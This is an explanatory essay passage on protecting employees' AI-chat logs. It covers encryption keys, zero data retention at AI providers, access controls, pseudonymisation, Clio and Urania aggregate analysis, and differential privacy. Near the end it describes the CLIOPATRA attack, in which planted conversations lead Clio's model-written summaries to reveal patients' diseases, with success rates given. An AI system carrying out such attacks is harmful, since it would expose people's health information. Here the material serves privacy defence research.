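The number of keys determines how precisely the company can delete. If one key covers the whole log, the company has to delete everything or nothing. Giving each conversation its own key lets it keep the keys for conversations under a legal hold and destroy the rest on schedule. Separate keys for text and metadata would let it delete them on different dates.

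The method fails if a copy of the key survives, such as in a backup of the key store. It also has no effect on readable copies, such as a conversation that an investigator has already exported. It also gives administrators a new way to hide evidence, because they can destroy a key to make an entry unreadable without breaking the chain. The program should therefore add an entry whenever someone destroys a key, recording who did it and why. Even then, the old entry can show only that something happened at 14:02:27 and that nobody has changed the record since.

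### Zero data retention at the provider

Under zero data retention (ZDR), an AI provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and responses after returning the answer. Companies mostly use it when their own software sends requests to a provider's models. OpenAI normally keeps records of such requests for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include the prompts and responses. Customers need OpenAI's approval to have that text left out.

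ZDR leaves the provider with fewer copies that hackers could steal or a court could order it to preserve, but it has many exceptions. Anthropic's version covers eligible requests from customers' own software and some use of Claude Code, but not the ordinary chat window in Claude Enterprise, which the handler would use. Some features need storage to work, so a company with ZDR that uploads files to OpenAI for repeated use, or sends Anthropic a large batch of requests to process later, still leaves that data with the provider. Anthropic doesn't normally block such requests, so a programmer could use one of these features without realizing that ZDR doesn't cover it.

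Providers also make exceptions for safety and legal reasons. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that people can review and report them. Anthropic may keep flagged text even under zero data retention (ZDR).

How long a provider keeps data can also depend on the model. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, though its *Covered Models* says that eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without it. In August, OpenAI said it could serve its most advanced models to businesses without retaining their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models after telling them in writing.

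Both companies have since designed systems that look for misuse over time without keeping readable text themselves, by moving storage to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, while automated systems examine it and send OpenAI only a limited signal about the kind of risk. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer has, so that OpenAI could not read the text if the customer destroyed the keys.

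"Zero data retention" (ZDR) limits what the provider keeps, but an employee could easily misunderstand the phrase, because the employer may still record every prompt in its own software, at its network gateway or in an archive. Under the new systems, a customer may have to store the text itself to get ZDR, as OpenAI's terms require. In at least one case ZDR also limits the employer's record, because Anthropic's compliance interface does not capture sessions on an employee's own machine when ZDR covers them. Otherwise, the employer's settings determine what the employer keeps.

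The new arrangement also changes who reads the text after an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that alerts go directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and that no Anthropic employee has to read the text. Banks and law firms asked for this because strict rules govern who may see their clients' information. A colleague is therefore more likely than a stranger at an AI company to open the handler's conversation.

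## Limiting who can learn what from the logs

The claims handler's company will always have to keep some text, because of a lawsuit, an open complaint or an alert. It can still decide how many of her colleagues may open that text and what everyone else can learn from it.

### Controls on opening a conversation

Role separation means that nobody can both choose whom to watch and read the results. In Microsoft's insider-risk tool, administrators create policies but cannot open the alerts, while investigators open alerts but cannot change the policies. Even Global Administrators have no access by default. The software enforces these limits, but the company can weaken them by putting everyone in a single role group or by having administrators let investigators adjust what triggers an alert.

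Approval by two people can be a barrier or a promise. If a written policy tells investigators to ask the privacy officer first, a determined investigator can skip that step. If the company encrypts each conversation with its own key, it can make skipping impossible by splitting the key. The program picks a random number r as long as the key k, gives r to the privacy officer, and gives the investigator

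s = k ⊕ r

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the two numbers bit by bit and writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The program then deletes the key, k. Combining s and r in the same way restores the key, but neither half alone reveals anything about it. This arrangement fails if two people approve each other's requests without checking them, so the second person should come from outside the investigator's department.

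Software can also block access to a conversation until the investigator enters a reason, but it cannot verify that reason, and "security review" would fit any conversation in the log. Requiring the number of an existing alert or complaint is stricter, because the software can check that the case exists and involves this employee. A manager who was only curious about the employee would then need someone to create a false case.

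Employers also need to log what reviewers do. Microsoft's tool records administrators' actions, including when they look at a user's activity. Such a log doesn't block improper access as it happens, and it deters reviewers only if someone who does not report to them checks it. That person could start with reviewers who often open the conversations of people in their own department.

The handler may be the best person to spot a bad reason for opening her conversations. If the company notifies her that an investigator opened one because it seemed to contain a client's diagnosis, she can explain that she invented the client for a training course. The company may have to delay the notice to avoid warning a thief, but it can set the system to send the notice on a fixed date unless two people agree to wait longer. Otherwise sending it would be left to the company, which has little reason to volunteer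 that it searched someone's conversations and found nothing. At a 1% false-positive rate, the handler could receive about 50 of these notices a year. That would be unpleasant for her, but it would put pressure on the company to improve its detector.

An agreement not to use the logs in performance reviews is also a promise, because software can't stop a manager from being influenced by what he has read. The company can support it by not giving managers the reviewer roles for the logs, and a German works council can make it binding. The agreement should also cover whether performance reviews can affect monitoring. With some of Microsoft's templates, a bad review could lead to closer monitoring even if the company keeps the logs out of reviews.

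### Hidden names and readable prompts

Pseudonymisation should let a reviewer judge an alert without knowing whom it concerns. In an example from Microsoft, a user named Grace Taylor appears throughout the insider-risk tool as AnonIS8-988. This makes it harder for a reviewer who dislikes Taylor to pick her out of a list.

Microsoft documents several ways that real names can still appear. The tool does not hide names inside files or in the details of an activity. Its Triage Agent, which prioritises alerts, shows real usernames on its dashboard. Alerts sent to eDiscovery or through the export interface also include real names, although spreadsheet exports keep the codes. An administrator can also turn the setting off, which reveals the names of everyone with a current or past match, presumably including people whom reviewers have cleared.

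On 8 May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that analysts would be able to read prompts and responses linked to a sign of risk without seeing users' names. On its roadmap, Microsoft listed the feature as launched by 16 June and explained that hiding names should not limit what analysts can see of risky AI use. According to the announcement's text in itelio's *Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management*, the feature is on by default, has "No impact to users", and requires analysts to have permission to reveal a name.

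The German technology site heise online compared the idea of showing more while preserving privacy to a square circle. Its headline, which said that analysts can deanonymise prompts, went further than Microsoft's text, because the new feature reveals the words and not the name. But the words can be enough. Suppose a detector mistakes a mention of maternity leave for a client's health data, and an analyst opens this invented prompt from AnonIS8-988:

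"I took over the Mill Lane flood claims when Priya went on maternity leave. My manager keeps correcting me in the Tuesday meeting. How do I raise it with him?"

Of the company's 10,000 employees, perhaps 400 handle claims, 12 attend that meeting and one took over Priya's files. The analyst could find that employee in the claims system within minutes, or might recognise her. The tool uses the same code for her throughout, so he would also know that every other alert for AnonIS8-988 was about her. "No impact to users" is accurate only in that she sees no change on her screen.

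Still, there is a good argument for the feature. If fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is right, as in the earlier example, analysts mostly clear innocent people. An analyst who can read the prompt can often close a false alert without learning the employee's name. Without the prompt, the analyst may have to identify the employee to find out what happened. Reading the prompt works well when it is impersonal, such as one with a made-up card number, but badly for the one about Mill Lane. The company could show the analyst only the flagged sentence at first, or send alerts to analysts in another office who do not know the staff.

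### Reporting patterns with Clio

Many people who want information from the logs don't need to read any conversations. Someone planning training, for example, wants to know which policy terms confuse people, not who asked about them. Microsoft offers a scan that combines users' activity so that reviewers can't identify individual usernames, and Anthropic's Clio does something similar with the content of conversations.

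Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The published research leaves out business customers, so the handler's employer would have to build its own version.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. An AI model reads each conversation and writes a short summary, which it is instructed to keep free of private details. The handler's question might become "asks how to respond to criticism at work". Another program turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses these to group the summaries. Her question might join 340 others about conflicts with colleagues.

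Clio then drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. For each remaining group, a model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and a description, again without private details. Another model removes descriptions that still seem to identify someone, and Clio arranges the rest under broader headings. The analyst might see "Get advice on conflicts at work, 341 conversations", but not what the handler typed.

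Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations. At those 2024 prices, the handler's company could process a day's 200,000 prompts for less than $100, even if each one were a separate conversation.

In the 2024 tests, Clio sorted 19,476 artificial chats into 20 broad topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. On artificial chats about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, an AI model found information that could identify a person, small group or organisation in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The model had correctly rated about 98% of a separate set of examples. But Clio uses the same kind of model to remove identifying information from its output, so the test could miss the same details that Clio failed to remove.

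The rating scale is also too lenient for an office. Clio accepts text that narrows its author down to a few thousand people worldwide, but that text may fit only one of the handler's colleagues.

The model that reads the logs also needs the option to answer "nothing notable". Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. An employer that asked what each employee did wrong would get a report full of mistakes, and nobody could easily show that they were trivial, because the report's readers cannot open the conversations.

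Anthropic also runs a version of Clio for safety work, without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can trace that version's results back to accounts, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* An employer could make the same changes to its own version, so if it promises to use "only aggregate analysis", it should also say who could remove these protections.

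### How a count can expose one person

Suppose a dashboard shows the handler's manager how many people in his 12-person team have asked the assistant about stress. On Friday it shows 5 of 12. Tom then leaves the team, and on Monday it shows 4 of 11. Unless someone else's status changed over the weekend, the manager can infer that Tom had asked about stress.

Both figures meet a minimum group size of ten. Hiding counts below five would not help, because the display would change from "5" to "fewer than 5" and the manager would reach the same conclusion.

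Anthropic describes a related problem, in which readers can work out the size of a category hidden for being too small. If a report on 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, the hidden "high" category must contain one conversation. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That is unlikely in a large sample of the public but quite possible in a team of 12.

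A minimum group size also fails to protect people when everyone in the group has done the same thing, since "12 of 12 asked about stress" reveals what each member asked about. The company can reduce these risks by reporting only on large departments and keeping the list of members fixed for each period, but it will still struggle to foresee every comparison someone might make.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what any such comparison can reveal, whatever the reader already knows. It works by adding random noise to results before anyone sees them. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, a Google system for analysing chatbot conversations, use a standard definition. A method M is differentially private if, for any two sets of data x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E,

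Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Pr means probability, and e is about 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure that can be zero. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with Tom's record as without it, or vice versa, so the manager cannot learn much about Tom from the result.

For a count to which each employee contributes at most one, it is enough to add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. This is a random number z, positive or negative, with the probability density

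p(z) = (ε/2) × exp(−ε|z|)

Removing Tom changes the true count by one, which shifts this curve by one and changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise's standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1.

| ε | Most that one record can change a result's probability | Standard deviation of the noise | As a share of a team of 8 | As a share of 10,000 staff |
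|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2.8 | 35% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1.4 | 18% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.7 | 9% | 0.007% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 0.14 | 2% | 0.001% |

With ε set to 1, a true count of 3 in a team of eight could easily appear as 2 or 5, and about one figure in 20 would be wrong by more than three people. Such figures would be of little use to a team leader, but an error of one or two people is trivial across 10,000 staff.

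In Tom's case, the Friday and Monday counts would each get their own noise. The true difference between them is 1, but the difference in noise has a standard deviation of 2, so the manager could not tell whether Tom had been one of the five.

This protection weakens as more noisy figures are released. If the dashboard added fresh noise every day, the manager could average 100 days of figures for an unchanged count and reduce the noise to about 0.14. The ε values of separate reports add up, so 12 monthly reports with ε at 1 have a combined ε of 12. The company should set a limit on the combined ε for the year in advance and show the same noisy figure until the next report is due.

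### Urania

Adding noise to a written description is harder than adding it to a count, so Urania bases its descriptions on counts. It first groups the conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that then appear too small. An AI model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a prepared list, and the program adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the description receives only the keywords with the highest noisy counts. Urania therefore does not depend, as Clio does, on an AI model to recognise and remove private details.

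Urania's privacy protection makes its results less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared it with a simplified copy of Clio and found that Urania covered 72% of the topics at the weakest privacy setting they tested and 8% at the strongest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". An AI judge preferred Urania's descriptions in most comparisons, but gave both systems less than 1.4 out of 5 on average.

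Liu and colleagues also tested whether someone could tell from the output that a particular medical conversation was in the data. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the attack barely worked on either system, the test is weak evidence of how well they would withstand a better one.

Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation separately. If the handler asks about her health every week, her 50 or so conversations in a year are much less protected together than any one of them is alone. An employer should count each person at most once per topic and limit how many topics one person can contribute to.

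Google has since used Urania to study real requests to create and edit images, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026). *SHIP* (2026) proposes a newer system and compares it with Urania and other methods that offer this kind of guarantee.

### An attack with planted conversations

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a stronger attack on their own copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical chats with public conversations and tried to discover each patient's disease. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations designed to make Clio's description of the group reveal the disease.

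When the copy ran on Claude models, the best version of the attack identified the disease for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts. The attack became much harder with more data. Among 100,000 conversations, a version that answered only when confident named the disease for just 2% of patients, even with five known symptoms, but it was right every time. In a smaller test across four families of AI models, Clio's privacy check flagged none of the 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease.

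Urania resisted the attack better than Clio. With ε at 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the AI models used, compared with 100% against Clio. With ε at 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Both settings give far weaker protection than any in the table, so the attack was not tested against the level of protection an employer should aim for.

In Anthropic's own audit, privacy researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users from the results of three outside studies, and they identified nobody. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know when a study was collecting data, and the conversations would have to get through random sampling and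 human review. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not rule out their attack.

Inside a company, the timing would be easier because a manager who receives the same report every month knows which period it covers. He also already knows a lot about his staff. But he normally has only one account, so he cannot fill a group by himself if the minimum group size counts different employees instead of conversations. The company should count employees, and have someone read the descriptions before managers receive them.

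### Questions that need an individual record

Aggregate reports cannot identify an employee who steals the client list. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it identifies patterns across many conversations. Differential privacy makes this limit stricter, since a report that reliably revealed one employee's theft would break the privacy guarantee.

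Aggregate statistics also can't reconstruct a single incident. They might show that 2% of claim summaries contain a wrong date, which would be a good reason to fix the assistant. But if a client complains about one summary, someone has to open the handler's conversation to find out what happened.

The company can let a few investigators read employees' prompts and send everyone else aggregate reports. A manager can then see how his department uses the assistant without reading anyone's prompts.
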